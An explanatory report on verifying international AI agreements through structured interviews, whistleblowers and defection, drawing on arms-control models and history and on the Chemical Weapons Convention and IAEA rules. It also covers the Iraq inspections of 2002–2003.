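# Interviews and Defection as Ways to Verify International AI Agreements: What They Reveal and Why States Resist Them

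## Checking an agreement through the people who do the work

Verification is any process by which members of an international agreement assess whether the others are complying with it. In arms control, for example, satellites photograph missile bases and inspectors visit them. Researchers have proposed similar checks for agreements that would limit artificial intelligence (AI), many of them aimed at chips and data centres. Other proposals rely on the engineers, managers and technicians who carry out the regulated activity, because they often know whether their employer has broken the rules. Another state can learn this from them by interviewing them on agreed terms or by receiving one who defects. Interviews and defection can expose violations, but they can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, which gives states a reason to resist them.

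The definition of verification above comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from the University of Oxford. The survey calls the state whose compliance is in question the Prover, and the state or international body that checks it the Verifier. When a treaty binds two rivals equally, each is both Prover and Verifier. The survey assumes that the Prover wants to appear compliant and will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

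A Verifier can work with or without the Prover's help. Unilateral monitoring, usually by satellite photography and espionage, needs no permission and is sometimes enough. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspection rules because nobody thought a state could hide a fleet under construction. Cooperative verification requires the Prover to take part, for instance by declaring its sites and admitting inspectors. New cooperative methods for checking missiles helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of weapons. Even then, US Secretary of State George Shultz told senators that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

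States demand more certainty when a hidden violation could harm them more. They concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect a major AI agreement to resemble the chemical case, since a state that complied while its rival secretly violated the agreement might end up at a serious military disadvantage.

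### What satellites and chip counts miss

Large AI systems need large amounts of hardware, which is hard to hide completely. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe how infrared images can reveal the heat of a concealed data centre, and how measuring its electricity supply gives a rough estimate of how much computation it performs. They also note that a state can counter these methods by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, or putting the data centre inside a power plant.

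It is harder to tell what the chips in a data centre are computing, because the building looks much the same whatever they run. Most chips that run a finished AI model can also train a new one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in its *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) that if a state bans large training runs and a data centre's operator insists that the machines only serve existing models, someone has to check the claim. Espionage and hacking can reveal a good deal, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they would give reliable, continuing access to every computation in a rival's data centres. Intentions are even harder to verify, and their survey leaves out agreements that concern only beliefs or intent because it does not count such promises as verifiable claims. An insider cannot prove what a government intended either,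 but may have heard the order or read the memorandum that explained a project's purpose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification for computing projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which would intercept data passing between chips or record physical signals such as power consumption. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence work. The hardware layers could provide more exact evidence, but a determined state could probably circumvent them until much more research and construction is done. The personnel layers need relatively little preparation.

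Researchers disagree about how far an agreement can rely on personnel-based checks. In Baker and colleagues' framework, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based checks are too unreliable, and create too many security problems, to be the main way of verifying an agreement, and would use them alongside other methods. The second view looks safer for now, because Baker and colleagues themselves rate the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear. Interviews achieve little if people can lie undetected, and whistleblower programmes depend on someone who knows about a violation being willing to report it.

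A big violation needs accomplices, which helps the Verifier. People have to obtain the chips, keep them running, write the training code and account for the electricity use. If each of *n* people who know of a violation would independently reveal it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 200 people and a one per cent chance for each, that is about 87 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if the state involves only 20 people, or if it keeps all 200 but picks staff who are a tenth as likely to talk. These figures are only an illustration, and real colleagues do not act independently, since one arrest can deter a whole department from talking. Still, the formula shows why Baker and colleagues tie the value of whistleblowing to both the number and the loyalty of accomplices, and why Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to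 evade it. Automation could also help the violator. Harack and colleagues expect machines to take over more of the work that goes into AI, which would leave fewer engineers as potential witnesses.

### Why a secret project is the harder case

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task in two. The Verifier must establish that the state produced the models and outputs from its declared computing in the way it claims, and that they meet the rules. It must also establish that there is no undeclared computing, which means no unexplained activity in known data centres and no hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips.

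Checking declared work gives inspectors something specific to examine, because a Prover can open the site, hand over records and make its staff available. Ruling out secret work requires proving a negative. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can give a highly credible account of what one team is doing and still have great difficulty showing that no other team exists. It can also publish a law against secret projects without being able to show that no official has ordered one anyway.

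One partial answer is to start from declarations, which contain concrete claims, and check other sources for omissions and contradictions. Another is to account for the limited number of chips. Suppose inspectors know of 100,000 chips in a country and can account for the work of 97,000. Then at most 3,000 of the known chips can have done something else. But 3,000 chips are still enough for a project of the size that concerns Baker and colleagues, and the calculation leaves out any chips that the state has made in secret.

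Testimony has the same asymmetry. An engineer who names a building and a date gives inspectors something to check, but a hundred engineers who say they know of no secret project prove much less, since the project's managers may have kept it from them. Inspectors who choose interviewees from a staff list that the Prover supplied will also not find the members of an undeclared team on it, so they may have to rely on a colleague who noticed something or a team member who comes forward.

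### Four ways of learning from an insider

A Verifier can learn what insiders know in four ways, which differ in whether the Prover consents, whether the insider intends to disclose anything, and who limits what the insider says.

| Route | Does the Prover consent? | Does the insider intend to disclose? | Who limits what the insider says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Yes, to rules fixed beforehand | Not necessarily | Both states, through the rules |
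| Whistleblower programme | Yes, to the channel | Yes | Whoever runs the channel, under agreed terms |
| Defection | No | Yes | Only the defector |
| Recruited spy | No, and it may never find out | Yes, sometimes under pressure | The spy and the recruiting service |

In a hypothetical case, a treaty requires states to declare every training run above a certain size. An engineer at the Prover's largest AI laboratory has spent four months keeping several thousand chips running to train an undeclared model. The engineer knows the site, the dates and the name of the official who gave the order, but also knows how the laboratory trains its models so cheaply and that a weapons programme uses the hall next door. The Verifier needs only the first set of facts to judge compliance; the rest is extraneous information.

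In a structured interview, inspectors question the engineer with the Prover's consent. The rules set who may ask questions, where, and on what subjects, so an inspector is not allowed to ask about the hall next door. The engineer may not want to reveal the run and may deny it. The inspectors then have to detect the lie, perhaps by noticing that a colleague's account of the same four months does not match.

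In a whistleblower programme, an engineer chooses to report a violation through a channel the Prover has accepted, either while staying in the job or under protection. A well-designed channel could collect the site and dates without collecting the training methods. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing among the methods that a state can use without the suspected state's approval, by offering foreign insiders money, anonymity and legal help. Without the Prover's consent, such an offer comes close to recruiting spies, and the Prover can respond by cutting its staff off from the outside world. To counter this, they suggest regular face-to-face interviews. An engineer who cannot safely send a message might still tell an inspector in person, so an interview can also serve as a whistleblower's report.

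Defection lets the Verifier question an engineer without the Prover's involvement. The engineer travels to a conference abroad, walks into the Verifier's embassy and asks for asylum. Nobody from the Prover's side is present at the questioning, and no treaty limits it to the training run. The Verifier will also want to hear about the weapons programme, and the engineer, who now depends on the Verifier for safety, has little reason to withhold information.

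A foreign intelligence service persuades, pays or blackmails an engineer into spying. The engineer stays at work and reports for months on whatever the service asks about and the engineer can reach. The Prover may never learn what information it has lost. A weakness of this evidence for the treaty is that outsiders find intelligence work harder to verify, as Baker and colleagues note. A government that accuses its rival on the word of a spy may have to choose between convincing other states and protecting the source.

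In this report, only a person can defect, by physically leaving the Prover and putting themselves in the hands of the Verifier or its allies, while a state that breaks an agreement commits a violation. The literature also uses "defection" in the game theorists' sense of breaking off cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Harack and colleagues write of states that defect from an agreement, and Wasil and colleagues write of detecting "defection or non-compliance".

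### Agreements between states in late 2026

Governments have talked about the risks of AI more than they have made binding commitments to address them. Countries at a summit in Britain issued the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Harack and colleagues cite it as a sign that governments increasingly recognise those risks, but it contains no procedure for checking anyone's conduct.

The talks between the United States and China matter most for verification between rivals, and they moved quickly in the second half of 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed limits for AI earlier that year but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In late September the two governments held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as their first AI dialogue. After the leaders' summit in Washington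 that week, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". The dialogue's stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

Neither statement gives one side a right to inspect the other's laboratories or question their staff. The incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own incidents, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by November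 the plans also included sharing methods for testing AI models. Shared methods would help a future Verifier, but sharing them does not show what either country has built.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

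The promise would be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they compare, with only limited prospects even after five years of serious effort. A satellite cannot detect whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The officer could tell an inspector, but serving officers are probably among the last people either government would let a foreign inspector question.

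## Why access that proves compliance can weaken a state

A government that is complying with an AI agreement may still refuse to let foreign inspectors question its staff. Even if the engineer in the hypothetical case could truthfully deny working on any undeclared training run, they would still know about the weapons programme in the next hall. This is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the access that shows a state is complying can also reveal facts that make it less secure.

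In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) use the tradeoff to explain why rivals rarely agree to avoid an arms race, even though they could often keep the same balance of power for less money without one. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because of what else the inspectors would learn.

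### A model of openness and arming

Their model has two states with a continuing dispute, whose stakes are worth 1 in each period. The Prover (state B in the paper) could build up its arms in secret, and the Verifier (state A) tries to find out whether it is doing so. Until the Prover succeeds in arming, each period runs as follows:

1. The Verifier either starts a costly conflict, which ends the game, or offers a division of the stakes. Conflict can mean war, but also sanctions, covert action or an arms race.
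2. The Prover opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts the offer, or rejects it and brings on the conflict.
3. If it has accepted, the Prover decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once, because the Prover wants to bargain with its new strength.
4. If the attempt fails, the Verifier detects it with probability τ. There are no false alarms.

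Openness raises τ. It can also help the Verifier and hurt the Prover in a conflict, since inspectors may recruit sources or identify buildings to bomb.

Without a deal, the Prover arms and refuses inspections, even though both states know that it is arming. It refuses them because they would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide the arms programme. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of a violation, although senior American officials treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s as a sign of guilt.

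In a deal, the Prover stops arming and the Verifier rewards it with better offers. If satellites and spies detect violations reliably enough, the Prover can stay closed. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

The symbols not yet explained are:

- δ, a number below 1 that expresses how much a state values the next period compared with the present one;
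- *S*, the surplus, or what the two states gain together from having a deal, which is also the most the Verifier can offer as a reward;
- *W*, what the Prover could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and so what it could then demand in bargaining;
- *V*, what the Prover would get if the deal collapsed before it had armed.

The right-hand side is the Prover's expected net gain from cheating, which is the chance of success times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the Prover's expected loss. The Prover loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and the Verifier detects it.

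As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and *W* − *V* = 2, and suppose that without a deal the Verifier would tolerate the arming rather than fight. The surplus is then the expected cost of the attempts the deal makes unnecessary, *k*/(1 − δ(1 − λ)), or about 0.263. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.13. If satellites and spies would detect only one failed attempt in five, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.28 × 0.263, or about 0.07. This is less than the temptation, so the Prover cheats. The two are equal when τ, the chance of detecting a failed attempt, is about 0.5.

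### How access can destroy the deal

Suppose admitting inspectors would raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected loss would then rise to about 0.19, well above the temptation. This would meet the first requirement of a viable deal, that the Verifier be likely enough to detect cheating.

The second requirement is that access must not tempt the Verifier to exploit what it learns. Let *M* be what the Verifier could expect from a conflict with a Prover that has opened itself to monitoring. A deal with access must satisfy the earlier inequality, using the higher value of τ, and also this one:

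1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value of the stakes over all periods, which is 10 when δ = 0.9. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal. The Verifier could attack while the Prover is exposed, which is worth *M* one period later. The Prover could expel the inspectors and then try to arm, which costs *k* and brings *W* if it works and *V* if it does not. The 1 stands for the current period, whose stakes the two have already divided. If the sum exceeds the total, no division of the stakes can keep both states in the deal. (If *M* is also higher than what the Verifier would get without a deal, the Verifier would punish a detected violation by attacking at once, and *S* and *V* in the first inequality must be recalculated for that case.)

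To continue the example, let *W* = 5 and *V* = 3, and let a conflict with a closed Prover be worth 6 to the Verifier. If inspections raise this value to 6.5, the left-hand side is 9.68 and the deal survives. If they raise it to 7, the left-hand side is 10.13 and the deal fails. The deal fails once the value exceeds about 6.86. Better detection would not help, because τ does not appear in the second inequality. The Verifier may promise not to use what its inspectors learn, but the Prover has no reason to believe the promise once the Verifier would gain more by breaking it than by keeping it.

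Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if openness had no effect on a conflict, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always support a deal, however much the Prover stood to gain by cheating. This depends on their assumption that periods are short, so that little arming can succeed before the Verifier reacts. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.12 raises the chance of detection needed for a deal from 0.5 to about 0.74. At 0.15, even certain detection is not enough. Speed therefore matters as well as secrecy, and good inspectors are not enough for a treaty on a technology that can produce a sudden advantage.

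In the basic model, one state arms and the other watches. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend it to cases where each rival can both arm and watch, as the United States and China would under an AI treaty. The deal is then ruled out if the tradeoff is too severe for even one of them.

### What makes the tradeoff severe

Harack and colleagues think the severity of the tradeoff depends mainly on how sensitive the information is, how narrowly a method targets the facts that matter for compliance, and how much unilateral monitoring has already revealed.

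The same fact can be much more sensitive in one place than in another. Inspectors checking an agreement on chips would want to know where all the chips are. A company may not mind telling them, but an army that depends on the chips would be giving its enemy a list of targets. The type of state also matters. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on public affairs with one where the military runs the sites and the government conceals much of what it does. Inspectors would learn far more government secrets in the second country. Governments have also worried about trade secrets, though Baker and colleagues judge that this concern has mattered less than security.

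A method that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff. Most methods proposed in the past would have revealed much more. According to Harack and colleagues, this is another main reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. Defensive and offensive work look so similar that inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry. How much inspectors must see also depends on what an agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a few large reactors and processing plants. To check the second, they might have to visit many military bases, because a state can do the work quickly on a small scale and pass it off as testing of conventional explosives.

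If spies have already discovered everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the Prover loses nothing more by allowing the inspection. Commercial satellites have a similar effect, according to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). A government has less reason to bar inspectors from a base to keep its location secret if anyone can buy a satellite image of the base.

Vaynman also asks whether a monitoring method allows "demonstrable control", meaning that the two states can limit what it collects and the Verifier can show that it has respected the limit. A fixed camera does fairly well, because the states can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector does worse, because the host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, and can confiscate the inspector's notes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around. No one can demonstrate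 what the inspector remembers, either. Interviews have the same weakness, and the person answering may also say more than the question required.

Better control cannot remove every risk, because sometimes the fact that proves compliance is itself dangerous to reveal. For example, a state may have to disclose where its bases are to show that it has not put a banned weapon there. Methods that reduce extraneous information do not help in such cases, because the Verifier needs the sensitive fact to judge compliance.

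### Warships, armies and missiles

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the tradeoff in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor without inspections, but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on either force would have required inspections. Inspectors could have verified compliance. Allied supervisors had checked German forces under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked.

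Britain did not want the same treatment. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen. France was counting on a British promise to defend it against Germany, and British ministers feared that France would lose faith in the promise if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain's weakness broke no rule, but Britain still wanted to keep it secret. The United States had a similar worry about what Japanese inspectors might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

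American intelligence analysts noted in a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also give away more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept them at their own production plants either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman credit to satellites. Satellites could reliably count missile silos but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

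Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead attribute the same success to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from civilian rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched larger civilian rockets from well-known sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites are most useful when the things they photograph look different.

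The best evidence for this tradeoff comes from the INF Treaty of 1987, because the governments reached an agreement after changing the proposed inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. As a treaty became more likely, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories, including those that held secrets about stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed the American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant.

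The negotiators settled on much narrower access. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American inspectors placed an X-ray sensor at the factory gate to measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Soviet officials later complained that even these images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought that risk acceptable.

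These cases show that governments knew about the tradeoff and argued over it, but not how often it decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study, including Iraq's, account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and causes other than the tradeoff may have contributed to them.

### The rival explanation from domestic politics

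Coe and Vaynman report that earlier scholars considered domestic politics the most important obstacle to arms control. In the United States, hawks demanded more intrusive verification than the Soviet Union would accept, while doves would have settled for less. Coe and Vaynman argue that this disagreement mattered only because inspections that prove compliance can also weaken the inspected state. If inspections had been harmless, both governments could have accepted as many as the hawks wanted.

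This is a good reply to the claim that hawks blocked treaties by asking for too much. It is less convincing as a general answer, because domestic politics also affects how dangerous a government thinks inspections are. In the INF case, for example, Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. In 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected in the Politburo that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would see how weak and disorganised they were. The political leaders overruled him. The military facts had not changed much, but the civilians who now prevailed were less worried about embarrassing the army.

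A state's public proposals can also misrepresent its willingness to be inspected. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. A historian who saw only the public proposals would conclude that Washington wanted transparency and cared little about protecting its own secrets.

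The recent decline of arms control is also hard to explain by the tradeoff alone. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Satellites improved greatly over the same period, which should have made some agreements easier to verify without inspectors. Worse relations between the great powers probably explain more of the decline than any change in what inspections reveal.

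### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe compare 29 cases covering 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period. They ask whether an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which affects how closely a Verifier must look. They also ask how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how much else the Verifier will see.

| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widespread is its use? | Cases | Typical result |
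|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and early space weapons |
| No | Narrow | 6 | Agreements in half the cases, including intrusive nuclear inspections |
| Yes | Widespread | 16 | Many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | Widespread | 5 | Almost no agreements; the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and it lacks verification |

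How much an inspection reveals about a state's military can depend on how widely the state uses the inspected technology. For example, the same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so states need inspectors to tell the difference. But an inspector in that plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over such inspections in 1967, it worried about industrial espionage in its nuclear industry and did not mention wider military risks.

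Anti-satellite weapons were harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s, both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits. The Soviet Union wanted them to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as a civilian vehicle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting satellites could reveal too much.

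Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this last group, which they call the "dead zone", and predict that attempts to control its military uses will fail. A Verifier would have to look inside an AI system to see what it was for, and the same methods might be used in many other weapons and products. The less a data centre's appearance reveals, the more the Verifier needs to question the people who work there. But those people are likely to know more of the state's other secrets if it uses AI widely.

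Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, except about weapons. They expect workable tradeoffs for most of the agreements they examine, including rules on what data centres compute. Vaynman and Volpe's cases do not settle whether this optimism is justified, because they cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They leave out components such as microprocessors, and none involves a treaty that counts chips or checks computations. But Harack and colleagues' optimism about rules on computation depends on equipment that would take at least a year, and perhaps several, to put in place.

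Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use a technology when limits on the technology itself are impossible to verify. Other states can often observe an attack even if they cannot inspect the weapon beforehand, but they can respond only after the damage. That might be too late for AI. An article in War on the Rocks warns that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, whereas some nuclear treaties rested on each side accepting that the other could still destroy it.

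## Structured interviews: the rules and what they can prove

Unlike a whistleblower, an engineer whom inspectors question about a secret training run may try to protect the employer and may reveal a violation only by accident. Interviews therefore have to produce evidence even without a confession.

### How an answer becomes evidence

Interviewers can question colleagues separately about the same events and compare their answers. The laboratory in the hypothetical case might claim that its chips spent four months running an existing model for customers. Two engineers can easily memorise that claim, but unless they have also rehearsed the details, they will find it harder to agree on which week the cooling failed, who was on call that night and how many chips they replaced. Baker and colleagues think that staff could agree to lie but might struggle to do so convincingly.

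Honest colleagues also contradict each other, because people forget. Suppose inspectors compare two engineers' accounts on five details. To use invented rates, say honest pairs agree on each detail nine times out of ten, and lying pairs, who have to improvise, agree seven times out of ten. At least one contradiction would then appear in 83 per cent of lying pairs, but also in 41 per cent of honest ones. Three or more contradictions would be stronger evidence, since lying pairs are about 19 times as likely to produce that many, but only 16 per cent of them would. Real inspectors would still have to choose between acting on one contradiction, which is weak evidence, and waiting for several, which would miss most of the liars.

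An answer can also conflict with what the Prover has declared. An engineer whose laboratory has declared only small training runs may know too much about faults that appear when tens of thousands of chips work together. Someone listed as having spent four months on a declared project may be unable to explain its purpose. Inspectors will notice such conflicts only if they know the field well. Wasil and colleagues list the need for highly specialised knowledge as one of the main limitations of inspecting AI developers.

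Accidental admissions are harder to plan for. An engineer asked who covered for colleagues on holiday might mention that half the team spent the spring in another building. That proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can ask to see the building and its electricity bills. They can also ask better questions once they have studied the sites and documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, did this in Iraq. In December 2002, it explained that its inspectors had first gathered information and could now choose whom to question, instead of interviewing many people who might know nothing useful (IAEA, 2002).

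Interviews can also expose attempts to defeat other checks, such as a state building a hidden flaw into its AI chips so that their security features give false reports. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors could question the people who approved the change.

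### Why the right person may not talk

Most employees will know nothing about a well-hidden violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named by the developers of three large AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Inspectors would have many people to question at such companies, but a violator could share the secret only with a small group that it had vetted and was watching.

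If 20 people in a staff of 500 know about a violation and inspectors choose 30 interviewees at random, the inspectors have a 72 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. That person must also reveal something. If each of the 20 would do so in one interview out of ten, the inspectors' chance of learning anything falls to about 11 per cent. The chance may be zero if the laboratory chooses the interviewees.

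People who know about a secret project may stay silent out of loyalty, perhaps because they believe it protects their country. Others may want to talk but fear for their jobs, their freedom or their families. Fear also affects people who have nothing to hide, since a government may punish an employee merely on suspicion of disclosing secrets. A frightened interviewee who gives short answers and asks for a witness may therefore be innocent.

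Coaching is difficult to forbid because honest organisations prepare for inspections too. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes a guide to help staff at industrial sites prepare for chemical weapons inspections. Staff need to know where the records are and which safety rules visitors must follow, but a meeting held to tell them this could also teach them what to say about a missing shipment. Inspectors might suspect coaching if everyone gave the same account in the same words, since honest people usually differ on some details.

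Unexpected questions make coaching less effective, but they also make it easier for inspectors to ask about secrets unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow, mutually agreed scope. However, the more precisely a treaty specifies the questions, the easier it is to rehearse the answers. To preserve some surprise, negotiators could agree on the subjects and leave the wording and follow-up questions to the inspectors.

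### What existing law allows inspectors to ask

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the inspected state a great deal of control over interviews. Inspectors may interview any facility staff, but only with representatives of the state present, and may request only information that the inspection requires. The state may object to a question as irrelevant. If the inspection team's leader insists that it is relevant, the team submits it in writing and the state replies. The written procedure protects secrets but removes much of the value of an interview, because officials can take their time and agree on an answer. If the state refuses an interview or does not allow an answer, inspectors can record this in their report, along with any explanation the state gave.

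The same annex protects the inspectors. Their papers are inviolable, so the host can listen to an interview but cannot seize the notes. Inspectors may also examine documents and records they consider relevant, and can check the answers against them. If a state has allegedly used chemical weapons, a separate part of the annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, also gives inspectors the right to interview possible victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. These people may have no connection with the facility that made the weapon.

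The IAEA's statute defines potential interviewees by their work. Where the agency applies safeguards (checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use), inspectors have access to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with" the relevant materials, equipment or facilities. The state can insist that its representatives accompany the inspectors, as long as this does not delay or obstruct the inspectors. This access does not quite amount to a right to an answer, and the clause does not say what happens if the person refuses to speak.

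*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441*, adopted in November 2002, went much further. It demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate, unrestricted and private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose the place, inside or outside Iraq, exclude Iraqi observers, and help interviewees and their families travel abroad.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA Statute | Resolution 1441 |
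|---|---|---|---|
| Whom may inspectors question? | Staff of the inspected facility; also victims and witnesses after an alleged attack | People whose work involves safeguarded items | Any official or other person they choose |
| Where? | During an inspection | In the inspected state | Inside or outside Iraq |
| May state representatives attend? | Yes, at facility interviews | Yes, if the state asks to accompany inspectors | Only if inspectors agree |
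| May the state object to a question? | Yes, and it may then have to answer in writing | The access clause sets no procedure | No |

An earlier draft of the resolution would have required inspectors to exclude Iraqi observers and would have let permanent members of the Security Council recommend people to interview. The final text let the inspectors decide whether observers could attend, and it asked all UN member states to recommend interviewees. The inspectors still chose whom to question, but the United States could suggest names, which gave Iraq a reason to see the interviews as a way to collect intelligence.

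Resolution 1441 is a poor model for a treaty between equals, because Iraq did not negotiate it. A delegate at the Council's meeting described Iraq's choice as complete disarmament or "serious consequences", according to the United Nations (2002). The United States, which supported these powers in Iraq, is more cautious about inspections at home. Under the US Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*, American officials must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times during inspections of sites in the United States under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's access. The president must also have counterintelligence risks assessed. American negotiators would probably want similar protection in an AI treaty.

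### Private interviews in Iraq, 2002–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled the rest.

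Iraq said it had already destroyed its banned weapons, but its documents did not account for all of them. A summary by the Global Policy Forum lists 6,500 missing chemical bombs and unexplained supplies of anthrax among the gaps that inspectors reported in January 2003. Iraqis who had made or destroyed these weapons might be able to explain these gaps. RFE/RL (2003) reported on 10 January that Blix and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, planned to intensify their interviews because of such gaps.

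The IAEA had begun interviewing nuclear scientists in December, and ElBaradei told CNN on 23 December that it was questioning people in private. Private interviews soon proved difficult to arrange. In late January, IAEA inspectors flew by helicopter to a former facility at Al Jesira to see one man alone. He refused, so they questioned him in front of an official from Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with inspectors (UN News, *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews*). UNMOVIC approached two people who also refused to speak without a witness, and it cancelled their interviews.

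On 27 January, ElBaradei told the Security Council that an interviewee had turned down the IAEA's third request for a private interview two days earlier, according to the text published by the Global Policy Forum. UNMOVIC had asked to see 11 people and had interviewed none of them in private. That same day, another Iraqi arrived with an official for an interview at a Baghdad hotel and insisted that the official stay.

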